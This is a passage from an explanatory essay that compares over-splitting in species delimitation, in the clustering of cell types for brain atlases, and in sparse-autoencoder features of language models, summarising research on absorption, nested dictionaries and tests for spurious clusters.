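All copies of a stretch of DNA, or locus, descend from a common ancestral copy. In a randomly mating population of *N* individuals, two copies last shared an ancestor about 2*N* generations ago on average, although the time varies greatly from locus to locus. If two populations stopped interbreeding, a copy from one and a copy from the other cannot share an ancestor more recent than the split. *Multispecies coalescent and its applications to infer species phylogenies* (Jiao, Flouri and Yang, 2021) reviews the multispecies coalescent, a model that combines these gene histories with a tree of diverging species. Biologists use the model in a program called BPP to calculate how probable it is that a set of sequences came from one species or from two.

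Sukumaran and Knowles (2017), in *Multispecies coalescent delimits structure, not species*, argued that this procedure detects populations. They simulated evolution under a "protracted" model, in which a newly separated population starts as an incipient species and becomes a full one only if a conversion event later occurs. BPP analyses of the simulated sequences sometimes returned the populations rather than the species. They concluded that the coalescent detects genetic structure of any origin and gives no way to tell which parts of it are species boundaries. In *Multispecies Coalescent Species Delimitation* (2017), they suggested renaming the multispecies coalescent the "Multipopulation Coalescent".

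Leaché, Zhu and colleagues, who include two of BPP's developers, wrote the main reply, *The Spectre of Too Many Species* (2018). They confirmed the over-splitting but objected to the test. The simulated DNA sequences depended only on when the populations separated, not on whether they had become full species, so no method could have recovered that distinction from them. They also thought the protracted model was unrealistic, because it turns a population into a species in a single generation, which may have been fewer than ten generations ago, and no taxonomist would recognise such a recent species.

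This shows that the simulation was an unfair test of BPP, but it doesn't make BPP's counts more reliable, because a biologist with real sequences may face the same situation. If speciation leaves no more trace in the sampled DNA than a population split does, the biologist cannot tell from the DNA alone which has happened.

Leaché and colleagues then described a more general problem. They simulated two populations that exchanged ten migrants per generation, enough that they thought any definition would count them as one species. Two gene copies, one from each population, shared an ancestor more recent than the split at 62.75% of loci, whereas two copies from a single population would have done so at 63.21%. At the time, BPP offered only two models, one population or two that never interbreed, and both were wrong. The two-population model fit slightly better because it could account for the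 small difference by dating the split to about a thirtieth of its true age.

With enough data, being slightly less wrong is sufficient. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ measure how far the one-species and two-species models are from the truth. After *L* loci, the odds in favour of two species have grown by a factor of roughly

$$e^{L(D_1-D_2)}$$

If the difference is 0.001, a thousand loci multiply the odds by about 3, and ten thousand multiply them by about 22,000. Adding migration to the model doesn't help, because a single population is still a false description when the correct one is two populations with migration. As the number of loci grows, BPP will merge the populations only if they interbreed at random.

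It is therefore more useful to ask how far apart two populations are than whether they are separate at all. Jackson and colleagues had proposed a genealogical divergence index for this purpose. When there is no migration, it is

$$gdi = 1 - e^{-2\tau/\theta}$$

where τ is the age of the split and θ is proportional to the size of the population, both measured in expected mutations per site. By their rule of thumb, based on a survey of earlier work, a value below 0.2 suggests one species and a value above 0.7 suggests two. In a simulation by Leaché and colleagues, BPP found strong support for five species in data from four interbreeding populations and one isolated species. Merging the populations with low values reduced the five to two, although the index for the merged group was itself in the undecided range.

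The index depends on population size as well as on the age of the split, so it can give contradictory results. Suppose two populations separated at τ = 0.002. If one is small, with θ = 0.002, its index is 0.86, and if the other is ten times larger, its index is 0.18. By the index, the small population is then a different species from the large one, even though the large one is the same species as the small one. Leaché and colleagues call the index only one of many possible heuristics. Yang's group has since extended this kind of merging to models with gene flow, in *Hierarchical Heuristic Species Delimitation Under the Multispecies Coalescent Model with Migration* (Kornai, Jiao and colleagues, 2024).

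Studies of real organisms show how much the species count depends on a method's settings. *Assessing Species Boundaries Using Multilocus Species Delimitation in a Morphologically Conserved Group* reports 11 species of freshwater fish from a model with a single threshold between species-level and population-level branching, and 14 from a model with several. In *Cox1 barcoding versus multilocus species delimitation*, BPP merged two mites of the genus *Caparinia* into one species under one set of prior assumptions about population size and the age of the oldest split. Under a more realistic set, it gave a probability of 0.51 to one species and 0.48 to two.

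In giraffes, strong statistical support did not settle the number of species. In *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, BPP and another program supported three species with a probability of 1, while a third program favoured five. BPP also gave the five groups a probability of 1, but only two of them had any fixed mutations of their own in the 21 stretches of nuclear DNA examined. The researchers concluded that the other three had never been completely isolated from one another.

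Hausdorf (2025), in *Species Delimitation Using Genomic Data*, tested several methods on four well-studied groups of species and scored the results against the current classification. By that standard, two methods based on the coalescent split all four groups far too finely, while a method from population genetics gave slightly too few species. The current classification is the sensible standard for a practising taxonomist, but the people who drew it up also had to decide where to stop splitting.

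Both sides of the dispute now accept that more data can increase the number of species identified. Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021), in *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, write that artificial species proliferate as biologists sample more of the genome and more places. They propose modelling how populations become species. As Leaché and colleagues had pointed out, the result of such a model depends heavily on the assumed rate of conversion, which biologists cannot estimate from the sequences alone. They could estimate it from populations whose status nobody disputes. The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017) reports simpler advice from Sukumaran and Knowles to add evidence from form, ecology or behaviour.

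Leaché and colleagues still find BPP's original comparison useful when the organisms look alike and live in the same place. Animals that could mate freely but have kept separate gene pools give much better evidence of two species than animals separated by a mountain.

### Counts in brain atlases

Neuroscientists usually build an atlas of transcriptomic types by iterative clustering. They begin with a table of cells and genes and proceed roughly as follows:

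1. They select the genes whose activity varies more from cell to cell than measurement noise would explain, and compress them into a few dozen combined variables.
2. They link each cell to the cells most similar to it. An algorithm such as Leiden then looks for sets of cells with many links inside the set and few to the outside. A resolution setting controls how small the sets tend to be.
3. They compare the resulting clusters in pairs and merge any two that have too few clearly different genes. They also merge clusters with too few cells.
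4. They take each remaining cluster by itself and return to the first step, selecting genes afresh.
5. They stop when no cluster yields a split that passes the merging rule.

Selecting genes afresh in each round makes the method sensitive, because genes that distinguish neurons from support cells are of little use for telling two inhibitory neurons apart. But in each round the method also searches for whatever variation best divides the remaining cells, so the final count depends heavily on the merging rule in the third step.

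Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute reported 49 cell types in the mouse visual cortex in *Adult mouse cortical cell taxonomy revealed by single cell transcriptomics* (2016). In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), they added an area at the front of the cortex and reported 133 types. Yao and colleagues extended the coverage to the whole mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (2023). A newer atlas, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025), covers a small region that regulates hunger, temperature and sleep.

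| Atlas | Tissue | Cells or nuclei | Clusters at the finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasic and colleagues, 2016 | one area of mouse cortex | over 1,600 | 49 |
| Tasic and colleagues, 2018 | two areas of mouse cortex | 23,822 | 133 |
| Yao and colleagues, 2023 | whole mouse brain | about 4 million | 5,322 |
| Tadross and colleagues, 2025 | human hypothalamus | 433,369 | 452 |

The mouse figures grew a hundredfold partly because researchers sampled more of the brain. This accounts for much of the increase after 2018, since most brain regions have neurons that the cortex lacks, but for less of the increase between 2016 and 2018. Zeng puts the number at about 110 types in each cortical area, so the count for visual cortex alone roughly doubled in that time. The second area added only a couple of dozen types, mainly because the two areas share their inhibitory types and differ only in their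 excitatory ones. By 2018 the laboratory had many more cells, but it had also improved its chemistry and revised its clustering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cell numbers.

In the hypothalamus atlas, Tadross and colleagues found a single human cluster of AgRP neurons, which help control appetite. Their earlier mouse atlas had five, but those came from 5,244 cells and the human one from 373. Having 14 times as many cells makes the random error in a cluster's average gene activity nearly four times smaller, so clusters with much subtler differences stay separate under the merging rule. The researchers warn that the five mouse clusters do not necessarily mean that the mouse neurons are more complex. They also had only 102 human tanycytes, cells that line part of the brain's third ventricle, and could not divide them into the subtypes known from mice.

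Resolution can change the number of clusters even when the cells stay the same. Tadross and colleagues clustered their 433,369 nuclei at five levels and obtained 4, 13, 52, 156 and 452 clusters. The top level separates neurons from three groups of other cells. One cluster of excitatory neurons at the 52-cluster level splits into 5 at the next level and 19 at the finest. A program called mrtree reconciled the levels so that each small cluster lies inside one larger cluster, so the neat nesting partly results from the program. The paper's abstract uses the finest count, referring to "452 hypothalamic cell types". The whole-mouse-brain atlas similarly groups its 5,322 clusters into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes.

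Zeng says that researchers can in theory subdivide transcriptomic clusters without end and that profiling more cells produces more clusters. She concludes that they need information about anatomy and function to choose a level of subdivision.

### No single height for cutting the tree

Publishing every level of a tree postpones the choice of where to cut it. An alternative is to find one cutting height that works everywhere. Fruit fly neurons are a good test of this because anatomists have already identified many of their types by eye. *NBLAST* (Costa, Manton and colleagues, 2016) compared the shapes of 16,129 fly neurons using a program of the same name. The program divides each neuron into short segments, matches every segment to the nearest one in another neuron, and scores how close the two segments are and whether they run in the same direction. A match scores highly if it is much more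 common between neurons of the same type than between random pairs.

The method can work very well. Costa and colleagues used it on 214 olfactory neurons whose types anatomists can identify from where the neurons receive input. They cut the tree at a height of 0.725, and most of the resulting groups matched a single type. The error rate was 1.4%, and two expert annotators needed three rounds of discussion to get a lower one.

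But a height of 0.725 did not suit other neurons. Costa and colleagues chose heights between 0.7 and 2 for different classes, and concluded that no universal height exists because some established types are much more varied than others. They add that part of the range may reflect inconsistent definitions, since anatomists may have lumped neurons in one class that they would have split in another. We cannot tell from the tree whether a universal height fails because the types differ in nature or because anatomists defined them inconsistently.

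Costa and colleagues sorted all the neurons at once with an algorithm that does not require the number of clusters in advance but has a "preference" parameter that controls how many emerge. They set this parameter to zero, the point at which two matched segments are as likely to come from unrelated neurons as from neurons of the same type. The algorithm returned 1,052 clusters, and they checked that experts mostly agreed with the result. This is a reasonable way to choose the setting, and they acknowledge that every method of setting the number of clusters depends on prior biological assumptions.

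### Testing a split against a single group

A researcher can at least check whether a split reduces variance more than it would in ungrouped data. Cutting an even spread in half removes about 75% of the variance, so a 75% reduction is no evidence for two groups, but a 99% reduction would be.

Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, built this comparison into the clustering of cells. Their method starts with a tree and tests its forks from the top down. At each fork, it fits a model in which all the cells below belong to one population, simulates many sets of cells from that model, and clusters each set the same way as the real cells. Because the simulated cells have no groups, any separation between their clusters comes from the algorithm. If the real split is no clearer than the simulated ones, the method merges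 the two branches and goes no further down. Grabski and colleagues argue that the usual algorithms do not account for this uncertainty and can make researchers overconfident about new cell types.

A simpler test, in which the researcher forms the clusters first and then checks whether they differ in some measurement, is misleading because the algorithm chose the clusters for their differences. If a researcher splits 100 leaves from the even spread at a length of 0.5, the two halves have average lengths of about 0.25 and 0.75, and an ordinary test would find the difference to be about 17 times its standard error. Such a difference seems very unlikely to arise by chance, even though the split created it.

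*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) shows that the problem also affects measurements that do not differ between the real groups. Its simulation had 150 observations of ten correlated measurements, with two real groups that differed only in the first and last. After clustering, the ordinary test also found differences in the other eight far too often. In an atlas, such measurements would be genes that appear to mark a new cell type. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2023) notes that Seurat, a leading program for analysing single cells, runs this kind of test and only advises caution with the results. Statisticians call using the same data to form clusters and then test them "double dipping". Someone who labels a latent after reading the passages that activate it most, and then confirms the label on the same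 passages, makes a similar mistake.

Chen and Witten explain why clustering half the data and testing the other half also fails. The researcher has to assign the second half to clusters using the same measurements that will be tested. Suppose the first 50 leaves suggest a cut at 0.5. The researcher must sort the other 50 by whether they are longer than 0.5, and the two groups' averages will again be about 0.25 and 0.75. New data are a proper check only if the researcher can assign them to groups without using the measurements under test.

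Chen and Witten instead ask how often the centres of two clusters would be this far apart, considering only data sets in which *k*-means would have returned the same clusters at every step. To find those data sets, they mathematically push the two clusters together or pull them apart and note when the algorithm's output changes. In their illustration, the centres are 4.37 apart, and the clusters remain the same at any distance above 3.59. An ordinary test compares 4.37 with all possible distances, most of which could never have led to this test. The corrected test compares it only with distances above 3.59, among which 4.37 is much less surprising.

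The corrected test has its own assumptions, including normally distributed noise. *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* (DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues) instead adds artificial "knockoff" genes that resemble the real ones but mark no groups. If the real genes distinguish two clusters no better than the artificial ones do, the clusters are probably a product of the algorithm. The autoencoders with nearly random directions, mentioned earlier, give interpretability researchers a similar baseline.

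### What a significant split leaves open

The test can reject a single group even when the data don't form two, because it rejects only a particular model of what one group looks like. Suppose the model is a bell curve. Cutting a bell curve at its mean removes about 64% of the variance, compared with 75% for an even spread. With enough leaves, an evenly spread sample would therefore fail the test, although it has no gap. A gradient in gene activity could produce a significant split in the same way.

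A split that fails the test doesn't prove that the cells are all one type. The 102 human tanycytes may well include subtypes that a larger sample would separate. *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025) warns that clustering without proper tests risks producing too few clusters as well as too many.

Clusters can also pass the test at several levels of the tree, so passing doesn't determine which level to use. If the 452 hypothalamic clusters all differed significantly from one another, the 156 clusters above them normally would too, and so would the 52 above those. At most, researchers can use the test to find how far down the tree their present data can support a split. With ten times as many cells they could split the clusters further, just as biologists can divide giraffes more finely with more loci.

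Statistical significance also cannot distinguish a neuron type from a temporary state. Neurons that have just been active switch on certain genes, and with enough cells in the sample they would form a cluster that passed every test described here. The difference would be real and the statistics correct, but the same neurons could be in another cluster a few hours later.

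## Why sparse autoencoders split and absorb features

Sparse autoencoders can split features to reduce the sparsity penalty as well as to improve reconstruction. Even when the network has a clear broad feature, one narrow latent can often replace a broad latent and a narrow one at a lower penalty.

### The cost of a broad latent

Suppose a network has a direction **w**₁ for words that start with S and another, **w**₂, for the word "short". Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Since "short" starts with S, **w**₂ is never present without **w**₁. To keep the numbers simple, let the activation be **w**₁ for 20% of words, **w**₁ + **w**₂ for 10%, and zero for the rest.

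An autoencoder with two latents could copy the network, with one latent along **w**₁ and the other along **w**₂. Both latents then have strength 1 on "short", and the average total strength is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1+1) = 0.4$$

Now replace the second latent's direction with the unit vector that points along **w**₁ + **w**₂. This latent can rebuild "short" on its own with a strength of √2, so the first latent can stay silent on that word. The average becomes

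$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.341$$

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but the second has a penalty about 15% lower. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the first latent's weights are **w**₁ − **w**₂, its strength is 1 on the other S-words and 0 on "short". It looks like a latent for words that start with S, but it misses "short" because the narrower latent covers that word instead. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption.

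The comparison is fair only if all directions have the same length. Shi and colleagues work through a version without this rule, in which the second latent has direction **w**₁ + **w**₂ and strength 1, and the average falls to 0.3. But without the rule, any autoencoder can reduce its penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Absorption can also develop gradually during training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, consider a narrow latent that has taken over a share α of the broad latent's strength. In this example, the total strength on "short" is then

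$$(1-\alpha) + \sqrt{\alpha^2+1}$$

The total is 2 when α is 0, about 1.62 when α is one half, and 1.41 when α is 1. It falls throughout as α increases, so even a small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Training similarly favours absorption in autoencoders that keep only the *k* strongest latents, because with absorption "short" takes up one of the *k* places instead of two.

### Three colours and three shapes

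A dictionary can also lower its sparsity penalty by combining features that have no hierarchy, as with the "blue square" latent that Leask and colleagues describe. Suppose the network has three colour directions and three shape directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each direction, and every coloured shape then activates two latents with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape. Each coloured shape then activates only one latent, with a strength of √2, so the penalty is 29% lower with the same perfect reconstruction.

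With three colours and three shapes, six latents are too few to give each of the nine combinations its own latent. A seventh latent could activate only on blue squares, and the latents for "blue" and "square" would then both be inactive on blue squares. Absorption and combination therefore both result from the incentive to activate fewer latents at once. With ten colours and ten shapes, representing each colour and shape separately would take 20 latents, while representing every combination would take 100.

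A researcher who saw only the nine-latent dictionary would find every latent easy to label. None would be for "blue", although the network has a direction for it.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and reproduced it in a simulation. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on data built from four features. It recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature failed to activate whenever the narrower one was present. The other two latents were unaffected.

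They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They prompted it for the first letter of words, a task where the right answer is always known. One latent in a dictionary of about 16,000 appeared to track words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on all the S-words and nothing else. The latent was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word, and a latent for variants of "short" was active instead.

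To test whether this latent carried the missing information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

Next they set the "short" latent to zero. According to Shi and colleagues, the model's score for the correct letter then fell by more than 6 points relative to its average score for the other letters, whereas no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was using its broad feature on "short", even though the dictionary's broad latent did not activate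 on that word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds released by others. On a spelling task, Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also point out that the measure depends on three hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. From layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards, it detects no absorption because the information about the letter has moved to a different token. Because the 0.35 figure comes from this one task, it is not an estimate of the share of all latents that have gaps.

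Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern with a different kind of category in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent activated on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in the dictionary with 1,000 latents did not activate on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

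A narrow dictionary causes a different error, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. When an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. This is not a mistake if the network itself has merged them. An overly broad latent can therefore be an artifact of the method, just as an overly narrow one can.

### What a wider dictionary adds

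Some latents in a wider dictionary capture information that the narrower one missed. Leask and colleagues looked for them in their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, each twice as wide as the one before. They added latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, a procedure called stitching, and measured the reconstruction error. Adding a latent should reduce the error if the narrower dictionary lacked its information, and increase the error if the information was already there, because the reconstruction would then include it twice.

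Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they used a rule of thumb based on how similar each latent in the wider dictionary was to its closest match in the narrower one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it was higher. Adding novel latents tended to reduce the error, while adding reconstruction latents tended to increase it. To avoid the double counting, they removed the narrower dictionary's similar latents when they added reconstruction latents.

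Of the 1,536 latents in the wider dictionary, 657 (about 43%) were novel relative to the narrow dictionary of 768. Adding all of them to the narrow dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, which closed roughly half of the gap between the two. One of the novel latents was for "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the narrow dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

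Swapping in the reconstruction latents, by contrast, almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of one earlier latent, as with base64. Others resembled several earlier latents, as a "blue square" latent resembles both "blue" and "square". A wider dictionary therefore adds missing information and also represents information already captured with fewer active latents.

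The figure of 657 depends on the similarity threshold. Shi and colleagues note that the similarities vary continuously, with no natural place for a threshold, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for dictionaries trained on Gemma. But the result is unlikely to be an accident of training, because 94% of latents had a match at the 0.7 threshold when two dictionaries had the same width.

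Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents can be broken into parts. They trained a small autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a latent for rugby included sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R.

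Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts, or meta-latents, and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Shi and colleagues add that the test used only the directions and did not check whether the network itself uses the parts. Leask and colleagues also had to choose a width for the small autoencoder, so the parts it found may be divisible too. They studied only two language models and none of the largest dictionaries. The decomposition is evidence against treating latents as atomic units, but the Einstein latent could still be a natural category.

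### Why the broad latent disappears

The examples so far show that splitting can reduce the loss. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a stronger result for an idealised autoencoder that can give its latents any non-negative strengths. Its best solution can't contain both a broad latent and a narrower one that is active only on some of the broad one's inputs.

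His proof starts from a condition that every pair of latents must meet. If there are inputs on which both latents are silent, the condition simplifies to

$$\max_{f_1(\mathbf{x})=0} f_2(\mathbf{x}) \;\ge\; (1-\cos\theta)\,\bar f_2$$

Here θ is the angle between the two directions, and *f̄*₂ is the second latent's average strength over all inputs. The second latent must reach a certain fraction of its average strength on at least one input where the first is inactive, and vice versa. For larger sets of latents, Dorrell's condition requires all the cosines to lie inside the smallest convex region that contains the latents' rescaled strengths on such inputs.

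Dorrell's example of a hierarchy is "dog" and "labrador". "Labrador" is always inactive when "dog" is inactive, so the left side of the condition is zero. The condition then holds only if cos θ is 1, which would make the two directions identical. In the S-words example, the dictionary that copies the network fails the condition because the left side is 0 and would have to be at least 0.1. The dictionary with absorption passes easily because each latent is active on words where the other is inactive.

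Because "labrador" never occurs without "dog", the autoencoder can reduce the "dog" latent slightly on labradors and tilt the "labrador" direction towards "dog" to make up the difference, which lowers the total strength of the latents. If "labrador" also occurred without "dog", the tilted direction would wrongly add some "dog" in those cases, and the "dog" latent could not cancel it because strengths can't be negative. Independent features such as "French" and "about cooking" therefore remain intact, as do mutually exclusive ones such as "mammal" and "fish".

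Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into exclusive groups. When an autoencoder splits "dog", it has a latent for each breed. When absorption occurs, it has one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. A botanist can classify a bush as both a bramble and a member of the rose family without a penalty, but training penalizes an autoencoder for every level it uses.

Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs did violate it when he ran the same autoencoder on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on much of French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical latent was active. Whether one latent is nested inside another therefore depends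 partly on the text. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may not be the best one.

He also explains where splitting ends. If two latents are active on the same activation, a third latent pointing straight at that activation could rebuild it alone with less total strength, because a straight line is shorter than a path with a corner. With enough latents, every activation can have one that points straight at it. Two activations can then share a latent only if they lie on the same half-line from the autoencoder's constant offset. Activations very close to the offset need no latent.

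For the three colours and three shapes, this limit is the nine-latent dictionary. If the colours also vary in intensity while the shapes do not, a pale blue square and a vivid blue square lie on different rays, and each gets its own latent. The dictionary would keep growing until it had a latent for every mixture in the data. Practical dictionaries are far smaller, but no size below this limit is a natural place to stop adding latents.

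### What a split can reveal about the network

Finding three narrow base64 latents in place of a broad one is not evidence for or against the network having a general concept of base64. Dorrell's result implies that the best dictionary would lack the broad latent whether or not the network had a broad feature.

The narrow latents may still contain the broad direction. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of punctuation marks, which a wide dictionary may split into commas, full stops and question marks. Each narrow latent's direction can still include a component for punctuation in general, just as the latent along **w**₁ + **w**₂ includes **w**₁. Chanin and colleagues' experiment with "short" showed that such a hidden component can affect the model's output. A researcher who wants to know whether a network has a broad concept should therefore look for its direction with a probe and then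 change the activation along it, as Chanin and colleagues did.

A lumper would be wrong to dismiss every split as a product of the penalty, since the latent for "make sure" contained information that the narrower dictionary had missed. Chanin and colleagues also found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a small l. They don't regard this split as a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may want either the pair or a single latent for the letter.

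Other splits do not correspond to anything in the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The data had only two groups, so the other 998 latents could not correspond to further groups. The null tests for cell clusters guard against the same mistake of treating every split as a real group.

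Makelov and colleagues also found a less clear case in GPT-2 Small. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to track which name came first. This property has only two values, but it was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. The latents might have different functions inside the model, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had tested this. Researchers would need to intervene on the latents separately to tell whether the model has one feature here or several.

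Even a wider dictionary cannot always describe a group exactly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask which sets an autoencoder can pick out. In the simplest design, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate all of the chosen latents form a region with no dents or holes. If the activations for labradors lie among those for other dogs, no such region can contain all the other dogs and leave out the labradors. They conclude that splitting is not a universal solution, especially for hierarchies.

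### Nested dictionaries

Since the ordinary loss removes broad latents, several groups have changed the loss. Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders are called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls. Their latents have a fixed order, and the first few must rebuild the activation without help from the rest. The reconstruction part of the loss is a sum over several dictionary sizes:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

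Here **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only, and 𝓜 is the list of sizes. If the sizes are 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the first 100 latents must give a good reconstruction on their own, as must the first 1,000 and the full 10,000. Broad latents reduce the error most when few latents are available, so they tend to come early in the order.

In the S-words example, suppose that the first latent must also rebuild the activations by itself. If it points along **w**₁ and is active on all the S-words, it misses only **w**₂ on "short", which adds 0.1 to the average squared error. If it is inactive on "short", it misses **w**₁ + **w**₂, which adds 0.2. Absorption still lowers the average total strength by 0.059, but it also raises the error by 0.1. For any modest penalty weight λ, the dictionary that copies the network has the lower loss.

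The best direction for the first latent on its own differs from both of these and lies 22.5 degrees from **w**₁ towards **w**₂, because "short" makes up a third of the S-words. With the first latent there, no second latent could make the full reconstruction exact. Training has to compromise between the two sizes, so a little of the narrow feature may leak into the broad latent, which is a mild form of hedging.

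Bussmann and colleagues' results fit this account. In simulated data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption, while a nested one kept its broad latents active and recovered the true directions with only slight overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, nested autoencoders had less absorption and fewer combined latents than ordinary ones, but were slightly worse at reconstruction.

A researcher with a nested dictionary can study a broad latent and its narrower relatives together, without training a separate dictionary for each width. But someone still has to choose the widths, and there are now several to choose instead of one. Bussmann and colleagues either fix them before training or draw them at random from a distribution that they choose. Shi and colleagues conclude that nested dictionaries can't show that the network uses a hierarchy, because they supply one in advance. The five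 levels of clusters in the hypothalamus atlas have a similar limitation, because a program forced them to nest.

The penalty weight also affects the resolution, with or without nesting. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one broad latent is cheaper than several narrow ones. In their model, *k* related features are present at once, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", and each consists of a shared "fruit" direction and a distinctive part of length α. The penalty here is λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. Using *k* narrow latents costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Using only the "fruit" latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The broad latent is cheaper when

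$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two fruits and α = 0.5, lumping gives a lower loss once λ reaches 0.5. With only one fruit present, the narrow latent always gives a lower loss, which agrees with Dorrell's result that exclusive categories are stable. Zhang and colleagues then offer a heuristic argument, not a proof, in which they assume that nesting fixes the first latent on the "fruit" direction. Under that assumption, adding a latent for each distinctive part lowers the loss when λ is below α², so the threshold in the two-fruit example falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

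Jin and colleagues try to prevent absorption without introducing levels. They add a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For a pair of similar latents, it squares each latent's strengths, adds the squares over the batch, takes the square root, and sums the two results. In a batch of ten words with the same proportions as the earlier example, two are ordinary S-words and one is "short". The dictionary that copies the network has a penalty of √3 + 1, or about 2.73. The one with full absorption has a higher penalty of 2√2, or about 2.83, so the new penalty works against full absorption.

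Partial absorption is harder to prevent. If the narrow latent takes over half of the broad latent's strength on "short", the score is 2.62, lower than either. The problem shrinks when the broad feature often occurs without the narrow one, as it usually does in practice. Jin and colleagues proved that their penalty discourages absorption only beyond a certain level, and found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained dictionaries exceeded that level. The penalty also favours lumping latents with similar directions, so a broad latent it produces still needs independent evidence.

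### Tree-shaped dictionaries

Researchers usually infer from activity which narrow latent belongs under which broad one, because the order of latents in a nested dictionary does not specify this. If the broad latent is active almost every time the narrow one is, they treat the two as parent and child. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule sometimes pairs unrelated latents. In one case, a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as a child of a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent was weakly active on the political words as well. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents.

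Cao and colleagues therefore train a probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and add the condition that both the parent and the child must point towards it. Biologists would also want a second kind of evidence before calling two similar-looking plants relatives.

Their autoencoder arranges its latents in a tree. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when its parent is. Training periodically moves unused latents to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, tree-shaped and nested dictionaries had similar amounts of splitting and absorption, and both had less than an ordinary dictionary. Another design, which selects latents one after another, had the most accurate reconstruction but did worse than the ordinary dictionary on both problems. Accurate reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether broad latents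 have gaps.

More parent–child pairs met both conditions in the tree than in the other designs. Some of the tree's pairs still failed the condition about directions, and many latents were never active. The researchers also choose how many levels the tree has and how many latents are in each, so a tree with four levels is not evidence that GPT-2 has four levels of concepts. The design allows a child to be active only when its parent is, so observing this pattern is not informative either.

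The tree also gives each latent only one parent. A latent for "short" must go under either words that start with S or words for size, although the word belongs equally to both. Unlike species, many concepts in a language model overlap in ways that a tree can't represent.

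## Continuous variation between types

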